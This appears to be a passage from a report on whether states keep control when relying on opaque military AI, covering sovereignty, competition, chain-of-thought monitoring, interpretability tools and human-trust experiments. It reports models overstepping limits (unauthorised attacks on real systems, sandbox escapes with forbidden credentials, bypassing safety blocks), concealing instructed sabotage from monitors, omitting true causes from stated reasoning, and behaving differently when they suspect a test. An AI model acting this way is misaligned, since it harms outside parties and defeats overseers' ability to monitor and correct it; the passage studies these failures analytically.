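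A state can also use a foreign model and keep control. The ministry could run a frozen copy on its own computers and test each new version before switching. Its own software would send some images to a second model or to human analysts, block recommendations near hospitals and keep the logs. In Wei and Shu's terms, this ministry is sovereign, although it did not build the model. However, nobody can inspect the weights and rule out that the maker trained the model to overlook certain vehicles, a worry the ministry would not have with a readable program.

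Wei and Shu acknowledge that nobody has yet developed empirical tests for their proposal. They recommend a design called the Energetic Paradigm, whose inner workings they keep secret, and Shu is affiliated with the Institute of Energetic Paradigm. Their definition also gives no way to rate a state that has four of the six elements.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, do give a formula, though for a country's control over AI in general:

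$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

Here $D$, $C$ and $M$ stand for control over data, computing power and models, and $N$ for how well the AI fits local languages and values. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights $w$, which add up to 1, reflect the government's priorities. In a sum like this, strong control over computing power can make up for weak control over models. In military command, however, even perfect logs do not make up for an update that the ministry cannot refuse.

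Five of Wei and Shu's six elements could be tested in an exercise. The organisers could cut off the main model without warning, or secretly replace it with an altered version, and see whether the staff notice and can carry on. But a state could have all six elements and still fail to predict what its own model will do, because a network built at home is as opaque as a foreign one.

### The argument from competition

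The argument from competition is that a state that lacks foresight cannot safely wait for engineers to understand these systems better. That may take many years, a rival may not wait, and a state that loses a war loses far more control over its affairs than one that follows advice it cannot explain. *The Metamorphosis* contains an early version of this argument, warning that attempts to halt AI would "cede the future" to others. Deeks adds that officials may feel pressure to approve poorly understood tools to win the AI race, and a summary of Deeks's book on the Social Science Research Council's website notes that China faces fewer legal constraints on military AI.

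Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024), in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same pressure as a danger. They argue that leaders who fear that coming second means losing would put speed and secrecy ahead of safety and deploy AI too early.

The argument's strength depends on what a state gains by rushing. Suppose two rivals each get 3 points if both wait and 1 point if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets $r$ points and the other gets nothing. With $r=4$, each state does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1 point instead of 3. With $r=2$, a state should rush only if it expects its rival to. The two states then need ways to reassure each other, and speed for its own sake does not help them.

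A hurried system that often fails, or that an enemy can easily fool, makes $r$ smaller. The Air Force's early planning software was very fast, but some of its plans would not have worked. States also have trouble knowing who is ahead. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie point out that AI is many technologies, that a lead in one may mean little in another, and that a sudden breakthrough could reverse everyone's position. They recall that in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans and British had stopped publishing papers on fission, and inferred that the Americans were building a nuclear bomb. A state that stops publishing about its AI could alarm a rival in the same way, even if it has little to hide.

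Rival states can agree to some limits on AI. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, as Shanahan (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. This is weak evidence that states would agree to limit other uses, because the two presidents may have given up little. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand over launch decisions anyway, partly because there is so little data to train a system on and an enemy could try to deceive it. Targeting and planning software offers an immediate gain, so a promise to limit its use would be harder to keep.

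States can decide case by case whether to adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a use as lower-risk when little is at stake, people have time to review the output, the criteria for success are clear, and a failure would not spread to other systems. A state can adopt AI quickly for such uses because its officials can still detect errors and override the system.

At most, then, competition justifies accepting less foresight, not scrapping the older systems a ministry would fall back on or installing untested updates. War games could measure the gain from rushing by giving one side a new system at once and the other side the same system after six months of testing, with both free to use decoys. If the side that rushed kept winning after its opponents had learned how the system behaved, the case for waiting would be weak.

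### Prediction and judgement

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubt that AI will push people out of military decisions. They distinguish prediction, which machines do increasingly well, from judgement about which predictions to make and how to use them. Machines may replace people where the problem is well defined and reliable data is plentiful. War rarely meets either condition, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect better prediction to make human judgement more important.

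The satellite classifier shows why. Suppose that testers have checked its scores against known buildings, so that 0.91 really does mean a 91% chance that the building is military. Let $B$ be the benefit of striking a real base and $C$ the harm of striking a school by mistake. Leaving the law aside, a strike is worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the building is military. If hitting a school is five times as bad as hitting a base is good, the threshold is 0.83 and the strike goes ahead. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 0.95 and it does not. The classifier supplies $p$, but someone has to decide what $B$ and $C$ are, and a system that produces hundreds of such scores a day forces that decision hundreds of times.

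Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that even junior staff will need to understand politics and local conditions. They also expect enemies to respond by attacking people's judgement or changing the problem the AI has learned to solve.

Their argument supports the first item on the test, setting the aim, but does not establish who sets it. Deeks fears that power will move from lawyers and policymakers to the engineers who decide which outcomes a system should prioritise. The engineers' decisions are still human judgement, but they are made months before the system is used, by people whom no minister chose for the purpose. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automatic modes, in which nobody weighs $B$ against $C$ at the moment of firing. Language models further complicate the division between human judgement and machine prediction,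 because a model that recommends a course of action has in effect valued the outcomes as well as predicted them.

A greater need for human judgement also doesn't ensure that people will be able to provide it. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher warned in 2023 that people who rely on machines may lose some of their own abilities. Staffing records would help test Goldfarb and Lindsay's view, which would gain support if headquarters that adopted AI then employed and trained more people to question its output, and lose support if they cut those posts and did no worse when the enemy changed its behaviour.

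### States have always delegated

Governments have never understood everything they act on. In June 1944 General Dwight Eisenhower delayed the Normandy landings by a day because of a weather forecast he could not have made himself. Deeks quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, as saying that senior officials must make decisions about technologies that did not exist when they were educated, and that they mostly never catch up. States also act on reports from allied intelligence services that will not name their sources. If states kept their sovereignty while relying on such forecasts, technologies and reports, they may also keep it while relying on an opaque model.

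Somebody understood the forecast Eisenhower relied on, which is one difference from the AI case. He could question the forecaster, and other meteorologists could check the work. An ally's secret source is closer to the AI case, since the receiving government cannot examine the source behind the report. But the ally can, and the government can ask it for more detail or send a liaison officer. With an opaque model, the government has nobody to ask who can explain the output.

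Doctors can use a drug that no one can explain if they test it on many patients and compare them with patients who did not get it. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Kissinger and Schmidt discussed halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with AI. Kissinger said that the researchers knew it worked but not why. A ministry cannot repeat a crisis many times to test an AI's advice, so for rare decisions it has much less evidence to use in place of an explanation.

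The history of delegation also gives some reason for concern. In 1964 the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress gave President Johnson open-ended authority to use force. Deeks thinks Congress would probably have refused such broad powers if more of its members had known the truth. States survived errors like this one but lost control of important decisions.

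Intelligence services could use their own records to compare reliance on AI with reliance on allies. They know how often allies' reports turned out to be wrong and how long the errors took to discover. If they catch bad AI assessments as often and as early, the state loses no more control by relying on an opaque model than by relying on a secretive ally. If they discover AI errors later, or only after someone has acted on them, the comparison with older forms of delegation fails on the third item of the test.

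## Tests of how far AI models can be explained and predicted

The company that built an opaque model can investigate why it gave a particular answer, though a government may have nobody to ask. The company's engineers can read the chain of thought, the reasoning that most leading language models now write before they answer. They can also record the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers while it works. As of late 2026, both methods give useful clues, but neither gives a full explanation. Most of this research concerns general-purpose language models, the kind that US Cyber Command wants on its classified networks, rather than image classifiers like the one that labelled the building.

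### What the written reasoning leaves out

A language model writes one piece of a word at a time, using everything it has written so far as input for the next piece. For example, a base has four rows of six trucks, and five trucks leave. A model asked how many remain may write "4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19" before it answers "19". If the model needed the written 24 to reach 19, the reader has seen part of the real computation. But a large model can do this arithmetic within its layers, so the written steps may have had no effect on the answer.

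To find out whether the reasoning includes the real cause of an answer, researchers change something in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. For the building, a test could run like this (the numbers are invented):

1. A model reads a description of the satellite picture and has to choose between "barracks" and "school". It chooses "barracks" in 40 of 100 runs.
2. The researchers add a sentence saying that a senior officer thinks the building is a barracks. The model now chooses "barracks" in 75 of 100 runs.
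3. Nothing else has changed, so the sentence accounts for about 35 of those answers.
4. The researchers read the reasoning. If it discusses the wall and the trucks but almost never the officer, it omits something that changed the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time.

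OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a broader set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. Some of them add a hint. Others check whether a reader can tell which steps a model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The reader is a second model, called a monitor, and its score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing.

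In 2025, Guan and colleagues found that training had, on average, done little harm to the monitorability of two OpenAI models. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors reading only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that also saw the model's actions generally scored lower on Astra too.

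Most of the drop occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. But in a few tests, Astra was harder to monitor even when both models wrote equally long reasoning. In one of these, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. An officer who consulted such a model about the building could mistake a repetition of a colleague's view for a second opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's, so it would help the officer to read both the reasoning and the final answer.

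### Models that need to write less

OpenAI also tested how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, by telling them, for example, to avoid certain words or to alternate capital and lowercase letters. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model that can reshape its reasoning on request may also be able to keep something out of it, so these figures are an early warning, though they do not measure monitorability itself.

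In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its written reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, but it still correctly named a public official from a nickname, so it evidently did not need the written reasoning to find the name. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

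Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is also better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters because the safety case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests partly on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic judged the gain too small to overturn that claim, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

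OpenAI saw no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning about a hard problem inside unrelated text, so people should still be able to read some of the reasoning when a task requires a lot of it to be written out. A plan for moving an army division might be easier to monitor than a one-word label.

OpenAI also told Astra to carry out small acts of sabotage during coding work and conceal them. Astra got past monitors that checked only its reasoning much more often than Sol did, but a sensitive monitor that also checked its actions caught nearly every attempt. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests do not show that it would attempt sabotage unprompted.

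Astra seems to behave better than Sol in ordinary work, though OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks taken from the company's own coding work, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified this misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less incriminating reasoning could have received fewer flags without behaving any better. Another test looked at actions instead. After a safety check had blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none, so part of the improvement is probably real.

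### Reading the activity inside

A probe is a small program that looks for one thing in a model's internal activity. To build one, researchers could give a model 1,000 descriptions of buildings that they know to be military or civilian. For each description they record the activity at one layer, a list of numbers $h$. They then choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

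comes out near 1 for the military buildings and near 0 for the civilian ones. Real lists contain thousands of numbers. With only two, $h=(2,1)$, $w=(1.5,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$ give $w\cdot h+b=1.5$ and $p\approx 0.82$.

Probes take little computing power to run, but each one finds only what its builders thought to look for. A high score shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not have used it to produce its answer. To test whether it did, researchers can alter the network's activity in the direction the probe picks out and see whether the answer changes.

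A more ambitious method, the feature map, splits the model's internal activity into a very large number of components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. It then traces how features in one layer affect those in the next. People name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, such as passages about trucks. A map can reveal influences nobody was looking for, for example that the model's answer about a barracks depends on a feature for American place names. But the map only approximates the model's activity, and the real cause of an answer may lie in the part it misses. A name based on twenty passages may also not fit many of the others that activate the feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple probes did better than features at detecting harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind.

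The newest tools translate a model's internal activity into words. One is the Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers compute these tables at many points in a large body of text and average them. They then use the average to translate activity at a middle layer into the words it makes more likely. For example, the answer to "Which currency do people use in the country whose capital is Tehran?" is "rial". If the model first identifies the country, a good lens should show "Iran" somewhere in the middle layers, even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

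Some of the tables are so noisy that they spoil the average. To address this, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activity, fit a separate table to each group and mostly discard the groups that give poor translations. Their version picked up intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though they describe this as an early result. Another Anthropic tool describes activity in whole paragraphs, which are easier to read than a list of words but sometimes contain fabricated details. The company's investigators therefore check whether the paragraphs agree with the output of a simpler tool that scores single words.

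### Narrower aims for interpretability

In a 2025 essay, Amodei hoped for something close to a full account of how a model works. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced narrower goals in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had made disappointing progress, and researchers had no good way to tell whether an elegant explanation was right. The team now works on particular safety problems and tests its methods on tasks where success or failure is clear.

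Anthropic investigates its models with tools that read their internal activity, but it interprets the results cautiously. When its staff studied a set of security incidents in 2026, they trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting these. They were less certain of the readings of internal activity, which depend on technical details and are more open to interpretation.

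In production, OpenAI uses another model to monitor Astra's inputs, reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools. Inside the company, the system ranks what it finds and pages the security team about the most urgent cases. In the sabotage tests, some of Astra's attempts received less than the top rank. Such monitors can help people detect an error in time, which is the third item on the test of control, but they do not explain how the model produced its output.

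### Four incidents that tests did not foresee

The best public evidence on whether laboratories can forecast a model's conduct comes from four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic discovered the incidents in 2026. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the exercises wrongly and left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as it does for such tests.

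Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared in July, before the company had found the fourth case, and treated them as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was simulated, and the company thought they attacked because they believed this. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

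In several experiments on the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, investigators changed what the model saw. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its steps. Since the model could recognise the signs, the investigators concluded that earlier steps in the run had biased how it read them.

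The researchers also reran the model from the point just before it committed to its most harmful plan, changing the evidence about whether its target was real. Stronger signs of the real internet raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attacks much rarer. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet made the model abandon its original route every time, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

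Anthropic calls this biased reasoning combined with recklessness, by which it means continuing with a task despite likely harm. The reruns give limited support to that interpretation because each one started from a record that already contained questionable steps, and the model may just have continued the pattern. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity added only weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state. The company searched the training data and found no single root cause.

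Similar conduct had other causes in other models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and it attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it found out otherwise, but that may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns. A clearer statement of authority would have helped with Opus 4.7 but might have done little for the research model, so a ministry that wanted to prevent a repeat would need to know which mistake its model had made.

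Tests before release had picked up milder forms of both faults. An earlier model had fixed prices in a simulated business and justified it, and another had searched for users' passwords. The tests did not show how far the behaviour could go. None had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 later raised, from very low to low, the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning those that act against their developers' intentions.

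This kind of behaviour can also occur without a bad connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

When Anthropic later ran its new monitors on the records, one that reviewed chains of thought after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's statements that everything was simulated as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A military headquarters that monitored a model only by reading its stated reasons could make the same mistake.

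Newer models do better on tests that Anthropic built afterwards. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two successors. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test enclosure, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used forbidden files or credentials in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These results show substantial progress on a known fault, but they are weaker evidence about faults that nobody has yet thought to test for, which are the kind the earlier forecast missed.

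### When the model treats the situation as a test

A test forecasts later conduct only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Let $s$ be the share of test runs in which a model treats its situation as a test, $m_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and $m_0$ its rate in the others. The testers measure

$$r=s\,m_1+(1-s)\,m_0$$

Suppose that $s=0.9$, and that the model never misbehaves when it treats the situation as a test but does so 2% of the time otherwise. Testers would measure a misbehavior rate of 0.2%. In real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, the rate would be close to 2%, ten times higher. Tests can also overstate the rate, if a model misbehaves because it has concluded that nothing is real. Mythos 5 showed that a model can draw the same conclusion on the real internet, so testers can't assume that this kind of misbehavior will occur only in tests.

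Apollo Research, an outside tester that OpenAI invited to examine Astra, found that at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol, but Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way. In its simulation of coding work, OpenAI tried to correct for models recognizing tests by dropping every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned one. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This correction helps, but it cannot remove cases in which a model treats the task as a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

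Anthropic looks for those cases with its internal tools. In 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, its reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimates whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection because the formula requires $m_1$ and $m_0$ as well as $s$. Researchers could estimate $m_1$ and $m_0$ by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and repeating the same cases.

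### What a ministry could find out

How much of this a state could do for itself depends mostly on its access to the model.

| Method | Developer | State with its own copy of the weights | State using a supplier's online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chain of thought | Yes | Yes | Only if the supplier shows it |
| Use probes and lenses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edit a past run and repeat it | Yes | Yes | In part |
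| Search the training records | Yes | Only if the supplier shares them | Only if the supplier shares them |
| Test on secret cases | Only if the state shares them | Yes | If the service is cleared for them |

Even specialist testers run into these limits. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. It had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's test awareness with that of an older model. Anthropic has given more access to METR, an independent evaluator investigating the incidents. For an initial eight weeks, METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. A ministry could ask for similar terms in a contract. It could also run a model whose weights are public and study it with tools like the improved lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released.

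A customer with no special access can learn a good deal from a model's answers alone. It can add a senior officer's opinion to half of its test questions and count how often the answers change, regardless of the reasoning the model gives. It can also test how reliably the model follows instructions. When the UK AI Security Institute explicitly ruled out use of the internet in a simulated exercise, Astra's out-of-bounds attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. A reminder of the permitted scope made Mythos 5 stop immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. A model may therefore be much less likely to follow an instruction that a headquarters gives only once, at the start of a long task.

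None of these tests used classified military systems, so nobody outside the agencies concerned can say whether a model that searches secret intelligence reports leaves out more of its reasons than one that answers health questions, or whether it treats a real crisis as an exercise. Officials with access to the secret material could find out, but they often lack the model weights and the specialists. The laboratories have both but lack the secret material.

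Showing that a model rarely fails takes many tests. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could, with 95% confidence, be as high as about $3/n$. After 300 clean tests that is 1%, or up to ten failures a day for a headquarters that sends the model 1,000 queries daily. The bound assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones and that the model does not change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came ten weeks after the release of version 5.1, and the rate of forbidden actions in the weakened enclosure differed nearly sevenfold between the two versions. A ministry that lets its supplier update the model has to restart its count of clean tests after each update.

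## Experiments on how soldiers and civilians use AI advice

An AI model's error does no harm if the officer who reads the output notices the error and ignores it. A ministry cannot learn how often officers will do this by testing the model alone. Since 2022, several research groups have given soldiers and civilians advice that appeared to come from an AI system and recorded how they responded. In most of these experiments, people followed the advice less than critics of military AI expect, but only some of the researchers checked whether people were right to follow or reject it.

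### When to give way to a machine

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is military, there is a simple rule. Suppose the officer is right with probability $a$, the AI is right with probability $b$, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

$$\frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a)+a(1-b)}$$

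which is more than one half whenever $b$ is greater than $a$. An officer who is right 77% of the time and disagrees with a system that is right 90% of the time should expect the system to be right in 73% of their disagreements. If the system is right only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 31%.

An officer who keeps changing their answer may therefore be using good advice well, and one who never does may be ignoring it. The officer can also do better than the rule by looking at the picture again and spotting the playground. Most of the experiments count how often people changed their answers, but we can't judge much from that count without knowing how good the people and the advice were.

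### Friend or foe in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

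After each answer, a supposed team member gave its own identification. Participants saw this adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They could then keep their answer or change it. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so even the adviser described as "thoroughly tested" was no more accurate than chance. Participants, who did not know this, changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed with them. They had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, where guessing would give 50%, so anyone who believed the adviser was well tested had good reason to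 switch more often.

The main result is a curve. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overestimate both AI and their own grasp of it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserved. For rounds with AI advice, they estimated the probability $P$ of changing an answer from the background score $x$, with other factors held constant:

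$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=c+1.289x-1.547x^2$$

The probability starts at 20% for people with no background in AI, peaks at 25% and falls to 16% at the top of the scale. This supports their theory, though less neatly than it first appears. The 16% appears to be the equation's value for a perfect score of 1, but the highest actual score was about 0.9, where the equation gives 19%. The peak is at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of the sample scored below 0.32. "Low knowledge" here means a low score on a demanding scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

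People at the two ends of the curve changed their answers about equally often, so the curve alone is not enough to distinguish the novice's distrust from the expert's good judgement. A smaller result, from people who had done badly in practice, is more useful for this. Horowitz and Kahn calculated what share of the changes prompted by the AI went from a wrong answer to a right one. The share was about 50% among people with little background in AI, which is what someone guessing would get by blindly accepting the AI's advice. It was nearly 70% among those with the most background, who seem to have told good advice from bad at least some of the time.

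The description of the adviser's testing mainly affected people who already trusted AI. Those with below-average trust paid little attention to it. A defence ministry that publishes good test results may therefore persuade mainly the officers who already trust AI.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

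The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians, at a rate of 0.065 compared with 0.116. They also responded more to being told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Their rate was 0.085 when they were told this and 0.046 when they were not, while the civilians' rates were almost the same (0.117 and 0.114). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

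The paper's tables of descriptive statistics give rates about twice as high, 0.14 for the cadets and 0.23 for the civilians, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could change an answer, would lower these rates only to about 0.12 and 0.20. The lower figures might count only changes in one direction, such as towards wrong advice, but this is a guess. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the civilians.

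Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These totals seem to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets' rate is uncertain (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) but clearly lower than the civilians'.

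Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, in about 45% of trials for both groups. This figure is probably much too high. The advice was right in only about half of the trials, so 45% would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with a person's correct answer, so there was nothing to change. If so, the paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias has little support.

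Kahn and colleagues point to the cadets' military education and training with AI to explain why they did better. But the cadets were also much better at the task itself. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, who were close to guessing. Someone who can see that the wing tip is the wrong shape has a reason to reject bad advice that a guesser lacks. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. If skill explains much of the difference, an army could protect itself better by keeping its officers good at identifying images than by teaching them about neural networks. It would have to keep up that training even after software took over most of the work, when dropping it would be tempting.

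The groups also took part three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft has not become easier and that the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that the later date explains some of the cadets' greater experience with AI, and Horowitz and Kahn's curve implies that experience changes how people use advice. Repeating the civilian survey now would show how much of the gap is due to the later date.

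The cadets followed the "thoroughly tested" AI more than the untested one, but the description was misleading because both were wrong equally often. An army would want its officers to pay attention to testing, since under the formula above they should give way only to an adviser who is better than they are. But officers who listen to evidence about testing depend on that evidence being honest, so a supplier with a flattering test report has more influence over them than over people who ignore such reports.

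### Approving strikes in Israel

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested conditions closer to those of a real targeting decision. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close replica of a military targeting system. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan to have military personnel assess intelligence about targets from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer the human analysts because someone could hold them responsible.

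*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm. According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information removed the gap, but the study's own abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), claims only that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

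This evidence is valuable because it comes from many people with military experience, and it weakens the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It is weaker evidence about whether they make good decisions, because the abstract and Shereshevsky's summary report approvals and trust but not how often decisions were correct. A reader's comment on Schneier's post mentions one more outcome, how certain people felt, which is also not a measure of accuracy.

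Because the experiments do not measure accuracy, they cannot show whether automation bias occurred. If soldiers approved bad strikes too readily whether an AI or a human analyst proposed them, comparing the two would show no special deference to AI, and the problem would go undetected. Similarly, a preference for human analysts is algorithm aversion only if the AI's advice was at least as good as theirs. An officer may be right to doubt a new system that has not yet been shown to work.

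### What explanations do to users

Explanations made people in the Israeli study more willing to accept AI advice, but that helps only if the advice is sound. In an invented example, a system proposes 100 strikes, of which 80 are justified and 20 are mistakes. Without explanations, officers approve half of each kind, so 40 justified strikes and 10 mistaken ones go ahead. If explanations make the officers more comfortable and they approve 70% of each kind, 56 justified strikes and 14 mistaken ones go ahead. The officers trust the system more but are no better at telling a good target from a bad one.

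If the explanations instead help officers notice faults, the officers might approve 70% of the justified strikes and only 20% of the mistaken ones, or four strikes. An experiment that records only the overall approval rate would show a rise from 50% to 60% with these explanations and to 70% with the useless ones, so the useless ones would appear more effective.

The kind of explanation also matters. According to the same reader, the second Israeli experiment gave participants three pieces of source data about the target. From such data, an officer can see what evidence supports the strike and may be able to check it, but can't see how a network weighed it. Another reader of Schneier's post objected that the data also don't show what the system left out. For example, three accurate facts could suggest that a building is a barracks, while the system omits a fourth, that children arrive there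 every morning.

Research outside the military supports caution about explanations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that explanations can make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs got people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or took a lot of effort to understand could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. This fits Simpson's tank example, in which the useful part of the explanation was an assumption the staff could check by sending a drone.

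### To shoot or hold fire

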